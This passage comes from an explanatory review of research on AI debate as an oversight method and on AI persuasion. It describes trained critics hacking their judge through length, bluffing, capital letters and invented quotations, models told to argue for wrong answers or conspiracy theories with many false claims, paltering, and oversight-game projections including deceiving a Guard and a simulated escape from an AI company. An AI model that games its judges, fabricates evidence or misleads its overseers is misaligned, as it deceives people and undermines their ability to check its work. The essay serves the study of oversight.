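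These good results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer. The judge turned out to favour length, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in their own account of the work that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

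As a remedy, the researchers limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. At 150 words, the critic was already using bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate the game, although the solver's accuracy did not fall.

Instructions affected the critic's behavior much less than the reward did. One version of its prompt told it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved like a critic told to attack. When it could find no real mistake, it criticized ambiguities in the question, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

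The researchers also told some solvers to give a convincing wrong answer. Early solutions contained slips like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", and after training with reward, these solvers ignored the instruction and solved problems about as well as the rest. This is some evidence that it is easier to convince a judge of a right answer than a wrong one. But solvers without a critic also came to ignore the instruction, so the critic was not the cause. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might also be harder to change than one that was only told to deceive.

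In a separate test, the researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change. The claim that lies are easy to refute assumes that a debater who can spot a flaw can also convince the judge of it, which the critic struggled to learn in this test.

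### When the judge can barely check anything

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve a problem itself. Solvers without a critic quickly learned to hack this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver rebut the critic slowed it further. With both, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been in ordinary debates under the normal judge, which had gained nothing from a rebuttal.

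This is encouraging, since a human overseer of a superhuman AI would also be unable to do most of the work. It suggests that further debate can partly make up for what the judge can't do. The transcripts are less reassuring, because the critic relied mostly on bluffs against the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and wrote in capital letters. The judge was easily swayed, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes it as treating the critic's stance as testimony instead of as a claim to verify. When the solver had the last word, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

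Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's behaviour need not affect the finished product. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. Judged by the solver's answer, the method can succeed with a dishonest critic, as long as the solver still does best by being right.

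The critic is the more informative player for judging how persuasive an AI could become. It fabricated quotations without being asked to, and its opponent, an equally capable copy of itself, had no rebuttal in which to expose them. So even when debaters are equally capable, the one who speaks last can have an advantage.

### Why other experiments turned out differently

Brown-Cohen and Kenton contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In that work, the solver became more accurate but the judge became worse. The critic learned to criticize every solution in harsh, general terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates where the critic spoke twice, it sometimes agreed with the solver at first and then attacked the solution in its final statement.

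The Elo model shows how a solver could improve under a judge who was so often wrong. If being right adds 200 rating points and neither role has an advantage, the solver wins 76% of the time when its solution is right and 24% when it is wrong. If the critic then learns tricks that add 600 points to its rating and work equally well on right and wrong solutions, the solver wins 9% of the time when right and 1% when wrong.

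Being right is still worth as many rating points as before, and right solutions still earn more than wrong ones, so the solver can keep learning. But the judge now rejects 91% of right solutions. If three-quarters of the solutions were right, only about 32% of its verdicts would be correct. The difference in reward between right and wrong solutions has shrunk from 52 percentage points to 8, and random variation in the judge's votes could easily obscure it. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits.

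Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the contrast mainly to the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems at the start, and its judge could already assess them well, so there was little left to learn from debate. They think this is why the other group restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly a page of text. The difference in problems is a plausible explanation for the solver's progress, but not for the critic's behavior, which was much the same in both experiments when the critic had enough words. The word limit seems at least as important. A critic with 100 words needs most of them for its objection, while one with several hundred can add paragraphs of condemnation.

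The experiments also give conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions, and many critiques of each, and assuming that each player would choose whichever the judge scored highest. On programming tasks and formal proofs, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic countered this, but selecting the critiques as well "adds little", as Brown-Cohen and Kenton summarise it.

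In the DeepMind runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn didn't help, probably because selection is a much weaker search than training. The best of ten or twenty solutions is still something the model would occasionally write, and an ordinary critic can handle it. Over a long training run, a solver can discover weaknesses in any critic or judge that never changes. If so, selection experiments will tend to make both judges and fixed critics look safer than they are.

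### How much depends on the rules?

Across these experiments, debaters arguing for the truth kept some advantage under training, but it produced reliable verdicts only under certain conditions. In the story debates, the judge could trust quotations. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge could do much of the mathematics itself, and the critic had to be brief. When the critic could write freely, speaking second and at length helped it more than being right helped its opponent.

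A word limit is a simple and sensible rule, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that it can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough for the judge to follow. This problem probably gets worse as questions get harder. A critic can discuss a boundary value that cannot occur in 100 words, but may need more to explain a flaw in the safety case for a new AI system. The developers would then have to choose between a critic that cannot finish its argument and one that has room to manipulate the judge.

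The limit also blocks only one trick. Invented quotations need a different rule, which is easy to enforce because a program can compare each quotation with the solution, as the software did in the story debates. It is harder for a program to check whether a confident statement about an unfamiliar theorem is true. Each rule blocks a strategy that developers have already seen, but a more capable debater under the same training pressure would keep looking for others. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They propose debate as a way to prevent it, but claim success only on the tasks they studied.

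It is also unclear how long the balance would last under more pressure. When the researchers matched early versions of each player against later ones, the critic appeared to stop improving after roughly the first quarter of training, and the solver after about 40%. So for much of the later period in which the judge remained stable, neither player was finding better strategies. The solver was also only modestly more capable than the judge, which could solve about 67% of the problems alone, while the solver never got much beyond 75%.

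Developers would easily notice a critic that won nearly every debate, because they can measure win rates without knowing the correct answers. They would have more trouble noticing that both players had become equally good at misleading the judge. Each player would win about half the time, as in a debate that works properly, so developers could discover that the verdicts had become unreliable only by comparing them with the correct answers. The DeepMind researchers could do this because they chose problems with known answers, but debate is least needed for those problems.

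## How far does AI persuasion go when nobody argues back?

In the training experiments, adding a critic slowed the judge's decline. But someone who asks a chatbot about immigration policy or a vaccine usually doesn't hear from a critic. Researchers have measured this one-sided persuasion in more than 100,000 people, compared with the hundreds who have judged debates.

In most of these experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, after an AI has argued for it. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating and that of a control group the AI did not try to persuade. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a tenth of the people moved by 100 and the rest stayed where they were. The effect therefore doesn't measure how often people reach false verdicts, and many political statements have no right answer.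 But the experiments show how influence over an audience that hears no opposing argument changes as models improve.

### Where the idea of a ceiling comes from

The claim that AI persuasion would soon stop growing goes back to *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 24 language models write messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues, and tested them in a survey of 25,982 people. Models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, were more persuasive. If *N* is a model's number of parameters and *N*₀ is the size of an average model in the sample, about 38 billion, the fitted relationship was

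effect = 5.77 + 1.26 · ln(*N*/*N*₀).

Doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase added about 2.9. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo, then among the most advanced models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

A logarithmic curve like this one has diminishing returns. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion adds 2.9 points, and gaining the next 2.9 takes another 90 billion. But the curve has no ceiling, so a large enough *N* would produce any level of persuasion. A curve with a ceiling has a different form, such as *c* − *d*/*N*, which approaches *c* without passing it. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether their curve bent more than a logarithm would, and found no evidence that it did.

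The true relationship must flatten somewhere, because nobody's agreement can exceed 100, but the formula doesn't show where. It also describes how persuasion changes with model size, and developers have been increasing the resources they use many times over. If, hypothetically, they multiplied model size by ten every two years, a logarithmic curve would give the same gain in persuasion every two years.

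The argument for an "imminent ceiling" came from a separate analysis, in which the researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, larger models were no longer significantly more persuasive, and the best models already had perfect scores. This reasonably suggests that small models had mostly been failing at the basics, but the score can't show what would make a model more persuasive than the best ones tested. Hackenburg and colleagues limited their claim to single, static messages and warned that training a model specifically to persuade might raise the ceiling.

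### What conversation and training added

A year later, many of the same researchers let people talk to the models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. So even if the 2024 estimate was right about messages, switching to conversation was enough to exceed it.

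Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training added 1.59 points to its persuasive effect, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. At that rate, raising the effect from 10 points to 20 through scale alone would take about two million times as much computing power.

Later training, which shapes how a model responds, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers' curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that AI companies had fully trained themselves, size and persuasiveness had no reliable relationship. The newer GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, against 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably a much larger model.

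Hackenburg and colleagues also optimised models for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. Khan and colleagues used a similar method to make their debaters more persuasive, but here the second model learned from changes in people's beliefs. The method added 2.3 points on average to two open models. The smaller one, which can run on an ordinary computer, went from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar to offer much choice.

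Other methods that people might fear had smaller effects. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. Prompts based on psychological techniques such as moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) were less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The most effective prompt, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, increased the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

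These results fit neither a hard ceiling nor a rapid climb in persuasiveness. They also don't measure returns to intelligence, because computing power is only a rough proxy for a model's abilities. All the methods so far came from people, and a much more intelligent system might find ones that no researcher thought to put in a prompt. Picking the best of twelve replies is only a weak search, as it was in the debate experiments.

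Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and found that the training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. The psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) notes in *Language models are persuasive* that, in the same study, less accurate conversations were not more persuasive, and telling models to persuade regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive. Falsehoods therefore look more like a by-product than a means of persuasion. A model pushed to make many claims may run out of true ones that support its side.

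### Against champion debaters and fundraisers

The ceiling argument depends partly on whether people are already close to the limit of human persuasiveness. If they are, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI should have little room to do better than skilled persuaders. The study of 18,978 conversations that Clark described in his newsletter, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested this. It compared several AI models with increasingly skilled people as both tried to change strangers' minds about British policy through text chat.

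The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote and did about eight hours of paid research. For their second attempt, they could practise against the AI, see how their earlier conversations had changed people's views, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

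| Persuaders | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Elite debaters moved attitudes nearly twice as far as random members of the public, so skill clearly matters. But coaching added only about one point, which could be chance, and no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who had initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. These figures are the closest these political experiments come to a rate of changed verdicts, and more than half of opponents remained unconverted even after talking to the AI.

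In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This is evidence against the broad claim that nothing could be more persuasive than people already are. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving a few pence to a well-known charity costs almost nothing and many donors are glad to have done it.

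The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading is a serious weakness for an election campaign, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because a judge who approves a dangerous computer program has done the damage by the time the belief fades.

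### More claims or better ones?

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The AI was not noticeably better than the best human debaters when it had to write at their pace, even though it had slightly more chances to speak. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. In Grace's terms, the models in the study seem to have little headroom in short, slow messages, and much more in producing a long, relevant answer on any subject immediately.

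Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra length matters mainly because it contains more information. The full-speed AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Their 2025 study found a similar pattern, in which each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

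The number of claims may not fully explain these results. Coaching gave the debaters about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to fewer than 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Either the people made up for it with something else, or the number of claims is partly a marker for whatever persuades. The researchers mention other possibilities, for example that a person who hears many arguments is more likely to hear one that suits them, or that people treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

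If the AI's main advantage is quantity, the reader's time limits how far it can go. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which takes around eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If the relationship is logarithmic, another 4 points would take about 110 claims, or nearly 6,000 words in the same style, and most people would stop reading before the end. A more capable AI might avoid this limit by choosing better claims instead of adding more. The experiment with short messages suggests that models were not yet much better than champion debaters at choosing claims, but it can't show whether later models will be.

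The limit is also looser for some audiences. A member of the public can close the chat after ten minutes, but an official whose job is to check an AI's work may have to read whatever it produces, day after day, and may receive many separate attempts at persuasion.

### Are people easier to persuade of the truth?

Researchers can't use political attitudes to test whether the truth has an advantage, so they turned to questions with right answers. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one.

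Some questions were true-or-false trivia. In others, quiz takers chose between a real answer and an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the fictional "Shiamesh" had no written language. A third kind was about events two weeks in the future, so neither side could know the answer. The best quiz takers and the best human persuaders each won £10. Quiz takers knew their partner might be unhelpful, but they were not allowed to look anything up.

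Claude got people to choose its assigned answer on a quiz more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. People were more accurate and earned more money when Claude argued for right answers, and did worse on both measures when it argued for wrong ones. The consultants in debate experiments could also mislead their judges, and the quiz shows the same danger with ordinary questions and a larger group of people.

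The quiz is less useful for comparing how persuasive truth and falsehood are, because people start with some knowledge. Suppose, for example, that people answering alone get 70% of questions right. An honest persuader could then raise accuracy by at most 30 points, while a dishonest one could lower it by up to 70. A larger effect for falsehood might just mean that accuracy had further to fall than to rise.

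Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, dealt with this by letting each of 3,996 Americans choose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that governments control behaviour with chemicals from aircraft. In the first experiment, participants' average belief in their chosen theory was 55 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. A later fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief.

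| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

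When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about equally persuasive arguing for falsehood and for truth. The three newer models moved people further in both directions, raising belief by 20.1 points and lowering it by 20.3 on average. Different participants and a slightly different procedure may explain part of the increase over GPT-4o. But if better models are more persuasive here, the truth did not benefit more than falsehood. In the story debates, by contrast, the truth did better as debaters became more persuasive.

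Making more false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive. Gemini made the largest share of false claims and was the least effective of the three at promoting conspiracy theories, while Claude made the smallest share and was the most effective. This agrees with the accuracy results from the political experiments, where falsehoods were common but did not seem to be the reason a model was persuasive.

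Arguing for the truth produced large changes more often than arguing for falsehood. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. That might matter for a judge who firmly holds a false belief and needs a large push to give it up. But small pushes, which are all an undecided judge needs, worked at least as well for falsehood.

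People were also more cautious in public than in private. Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say whether they would share it. The proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by fewer than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, even though private belief moved about as far in both cases. The researchers suggest that people worry about damaging their reputation by spreading something false. If so, judges who have to defend their verdicts publicly might be harder to mislead than anonymous ones, though nobody tested this.

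GPT-5.2, a fourth model in the same experiment, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories and often argued against them. When researchers asked it to promote one, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Refusals like these protect people from users who want to spread falsehoods, but they do not show how persuasive the model would be if it were trying to mislead someone for its own reasons.

### What changes a believer's mind?

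An optimistic explanation for the results of the conspiracy theory experiments is that people respond to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this explanation in *Just the Facts* with people who firmly believed a conspiracy theory and rated their belief at about 82 out of 100 on average. In the standard version, an AI argued against the theory and belief fell by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

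Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate or telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

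Removing facts also removed sources, precise details and logical argument, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of any one of them. An analysis of the conversations found that nearly half of the AI's claims in the standard version were specific and checkable, such as that the flag on the moon had a rod along its top edge. Others were about what would count as good evidence, or about logic, such as that faking the moon landings would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for fifty years. Changes in belief were larger in conversations with more direct rebuttal or more references to experts and sources, but not in those with more rapport or storytelling.

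In the conspiracy experiment, halving the length of the AI's answers reduced the number of claims from about 26 to 18, yet belief fell slightly further. This seems to conflict with the idea that quantity is what persuades. But the pattern in the political experiments suggests such a cut would weaken the effect by only about 1.5 points, and the conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from quantity. Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right counter-evidence may matter more than the amount.

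### Can invented facts do the same work?

Stafford thinks the importance of facts is good news. He argues that models persuade people the way other people do, with evidence and arguments, and that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a mind. If persuasion depends on evidence, it has to work "with the grain of reality", which favors whoever has the better case. In a later commentary, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, he writes that persuasion "will ultimately ground out on what can reasonably be claimed about reality".

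Stafford anticipates the objection that models could make up their facts. He replies that people believe chatbots because they expect them to be reliable, and would stop trusting them if they started spreading lies. Printers have been able to fill books with lies for centuries, but this hasn't given them the power to make people believe whatever they print. People also hear from other sources, so someone who has talked to a persuasive model may later drift back to their earlier beliefs. Stafford accepts that persuading people of falsehoods can work for a while.

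In most of these experiments, a "fact" is any statement that someone could check, whether or not it is true. Gemini and Grok moved people towards conspiracy theories by 16 and 21 points, and more than 80% of the claims they used were false. In the 2026 political experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people accept a claim depends on whether it sounds reasonable to them, and a fluent model can invent reasonable-sounding claims about almost any subject they do not know well.

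People were also poor at noticing that they were being misled. In those political experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants who heard the AI promote a theory rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than did participants who heard it argue against one, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. So Stafford's correction by lost trust can't begin during the conversation, but only once people find out that they were misled.

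That will happen with some subjects. Someone who gets wet after following bad weather advice will trust the adviser less next time. But a person who accepts a false account of how an AI system works may never learn the truth, or may learn it only after something has gone wrong. Stafford's argument is about the long run, but these experiments could not test the long-run effects of falsehoods. For good ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims right after taking their measurements, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

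Stafford's argument is stronger when something forces the persuader to be accurate. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its persuasive effect when promoting conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but barely changed its effect when arguing against them. This looks like a large advantage for the truth, and the setup resembles the story debates, where software checked the quotations.

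However, part of the reduction came from the model's refusal to mislead. In about 15% of conversations, it did not really argue for the theory, often because it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief rose by around 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard effect. A persuader that never changed sides might therefore keep well over half of its power to mislead while making only accurate claims. This estimate is rough because the model may have abandoned the theories that were hardest to defend.

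It could do this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can mention a real government experiment, leave out that it ended decades ago, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. The consultant in the lease example did the same by using genuine quotations but omitting one sentence. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, because each one is true, so someone has to supply the missing fact.

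Costello and colleagues did include a rebuttal, but only after the persuasion was over. Participants who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory had a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the persuasion. A good rebuttal can evidently undo much of the effect of one-sided persuasion. But the researchers had told participants before the rebuttal that the AI had misled them, and the AI that had argued for the theory had no chance to reply.

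## Do results from evenly matched debates extend to a much more capable liar?

Lying is easier against a weak opponent than against an equal, and harder than with no opponent, but few experiments show by how much. Debate researchers usually set a model against a copy of itself, and persuasion researchers usually provide no opponent. Any claim about how a far more capable AI would fare against a weaker honest debater is therefore an extrapolation.

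### What a lead in skill is worth

The Elo model introduced earlier shows what the extrapolation depends on. It is only an illustration, because nobody has checked it against debates between very unequal opponents. With *d* for the truth advantage, and *t* and *f* for the skills of the truthful and lying debaters, the chance that the truth wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*d* + *t* − *f*)/400)).

If the debaters are equally skilled, *t* and *f* cancel, so evenly matched debates measure only *d*. When Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the truth won 88% of the time. This gives

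*d* = 400 · log₁₀(0.88/0.12) ≈ 346 points.

A liar 346 points more skilled than its honest opponent would cancel this advantage, so the truth would win half the time. Against a liar with a 600-point lead, the truth would win about 19% of the time. The table shows how often the truth would win under this model, starting from three results for evenly matched debates.

| Source of *d* | *d* | Equal skill | Liar leads by 200 | Liar leads by 346 | Liar leads by 600 |
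|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging with verified quotations (Khan and colleagues) | 346 | 88% | 70% | 50% | 19% |
| AI judging with verified quotations (Khan and colleagues) | 200 | 76% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
| People judging with nothing to consult (Carro and colleagues) | 53 | 58% | 30% | 16% | 4% |

These figures assume that *d* is the same for all debaters, but Khan and colleagues found that the truth advantage was larger for more skilled ones. That would not necessarily help an honest debater who was less skilled than the liar. They rated each debater separately for true and false answers, so the result of a debate depends on the honest debater's rating for true answers and the liar's rating for false ones.

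As an invented example, suppose *d* starts at 200, and each 100 points of general skill adds 120 points to a debater's rating when it argues for true answers and 80 when it argues for false ones. If both debaters gain 500 points of general skill, *d* rises to 400 and the honest debater wins 91% of the time. If only the liar gains 500 points, the honest debater wins 24% of the time. Judges could therefore become more accurate in evenly matched debates while the most skilled liar became more dangerous to everyone less skilled.

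A weaker honest debater would be safe only if the liar's rating for false answers stopped rising at some point. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's skill stopped improving when it chose from more than sixteen draft arguments. They suspect this was because they had also changed a setting to make the drafts more varied, and had changed it too much. The result also covers only extra drafts from one model, and a more capable model could write drafts that GPT-4-Turbo never would.

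The tournament included debates between unequal models, but few were lopsided because it paired each debater with the nearest-ranked opponent it had not yet met. This is an efficient way to rank twenty debaters, but it means the ratings predict how the best debater would do against the worst mainly by adding up the results of closer debates.

### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the capability gap widens. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. In their version of debate, the judge is the Guard and both debaters count as Houdinis, so they measured the gap between the debaters and the judge, not between the two debaters.

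The researchers played Guards against Houdinis and used the results to give each model an Elo rating in each role. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, *g*, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that reflects people's preferences among models' answers. They expected skill at any such game to follow the curve

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α* · [max(0, *g* − *g*₁) − max(0, *g* − *g*₂)].

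Below *g*₁, a model cannot really play the game, and its rating stays at *E*₁. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, each point of general ability adds *α* points of skill. Above *g*₂, further ability adds nothing. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Models showed all three phases in a counting game that has a known winning strategy. If skill at lying to a given judge also stopped rising at some *g*₂, persuasion would be limited even against a weaker opponent, provided the honest debater could still win some debates at that point.

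To test debate, Engels and colleagues used thirteen models and twenty questions from each of four collections. Two debaters argued for three rounds before a judge who could not see any source text. On common misconceptions, the QuALITY stories and logic puzzles, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were rated about the same as less capable ones. On BoolQ, a collection of everyday yes-or-no questions, both judges' and debaters' ratings changed little with capability.

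The flat ratings for debaters mean that strong debaters misled a given judge about as often as weak ones did. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters work against each other. In the simple model, this happens when *t* and *f* cancel. But they also did not reproduce Khan and colleagues' trend, in which better debaters made judges more accurate. That trend would have lowered the debaters' ratings as Houdinis. With only twenty questions per collection, the experiment could easily have missed a modest trend.

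Two of their other games give some evidence against the idea that deception improves especially fast with intelligence, at least among the models tested. In Mafia, where one player hides a secret role from five others, general ability improved detection more than deception. In a game about hiding a flaw in a computer program, more capable models won more often, but only because more of their sabotaged programs worked. When a program did work, the Guard was no more likely to miss the flaw if a more capable model had hidden it.

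Engels and colleagues then considered a chain of overseers for a much more capable model. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Four steps with a 90% chance each, for example, would give 66%. The researchers calculated the best number of steps and projected the chance of success when the final model was 400 points more capable than the first overseer. That chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company.

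A 51.7% chance in Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Debate looks far better than the other games partly because a random player almost never wins those.

The projection is also uncertain because it goes beyond the data. The models in the debate experiment spanned only 274 points of general ability, so no pair differed by 400. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines and assumed that neither side would reach a ceiling. They acknowledge that Chatbot Arena scores are an imperfect measure of intelligence and that success at one step of a chain might depend on success at another. They also acknowledge that their models deceived because a prompt told them to, not because of training. They left out cases where some positions are easier to argue whether or not they are true.

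### Human judges will not keep up

Encouragingly, better judges did better in those debates. But people will not become much better judges as AI debaters improve, so a human overseer may eventually face arguments too hard to follow.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed judge can cope with improving debaters. In Engels and colleagues' experiment, judges did no worse against more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues kept a judge fairly stable while a stronger model trained against it. But the strongest models in both experiments were much closer in capability to their judges than a superhuman AI would be to a person.

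*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) concludes that weaker judges could meaningfully assess even superintelligent models, because winning a debate requires explicit reasoning that such judges can evaluate. In its experiment, seven models each judged a tournament between the same four debaters. Six judges ranked the debaters identically, while the weakest, Mistral 7B, could not tell them apart.

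Results from evenly matched debates don't necessarily extend to a much more capable liar. The experiment shows that judges can agree on who debates best, but the best debater may be arguing for the false answer. If one side is much more skilled, a judge who reliably rewards skill will choose that side. Mistral 7B's failure also suggests that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to follow a debate, and that level could be higher for debates between more capable models.

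People can still judge better without becoming smarter, for example by voting. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's verdicts on the same question and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. In the Elo model, this would raise *d* from 346 to between 512 and 676. A liar would then need a much larger lead to win half the time. That lead would be smaller than these numbers imply if the liar could find mistakes that most of the judges share.

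*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) documents such mistakes in debates where one side exploited a cognitive bias, such as a preference for wordy arguments. People sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases. If the debaters were otherwise equally persuasive, exploiting the bias added about 83 rating points, which would more than cancel the advantage of arguing for the truth in Carro and colleagues' study.

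Noticing the bias did not seem to help. Judges whose comments alluded to it chose the biased debater 62% of the time, compared with 64% for those who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning, and 47% for those who pointed out a flaw in the reasoning. Only eight judges decided because of inconsistencies in the debate, and two of them chose the biased debater. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that training people to check arguments may protect them better than warning them about manipulation.

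In an evenly matched debate, both sides could exploit the same bias, and the effects might cancel out. A more capable liar could also exploit biases that its opponent hasn't noticed.

### Liars trained to be honest

Even the values of *d* in the table may be too high. Developers train most commercial models to be honest, so the models that play liars in these experiments may be unusually bad at lying. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* acknowledges that this training may hamper the dishonest debater.

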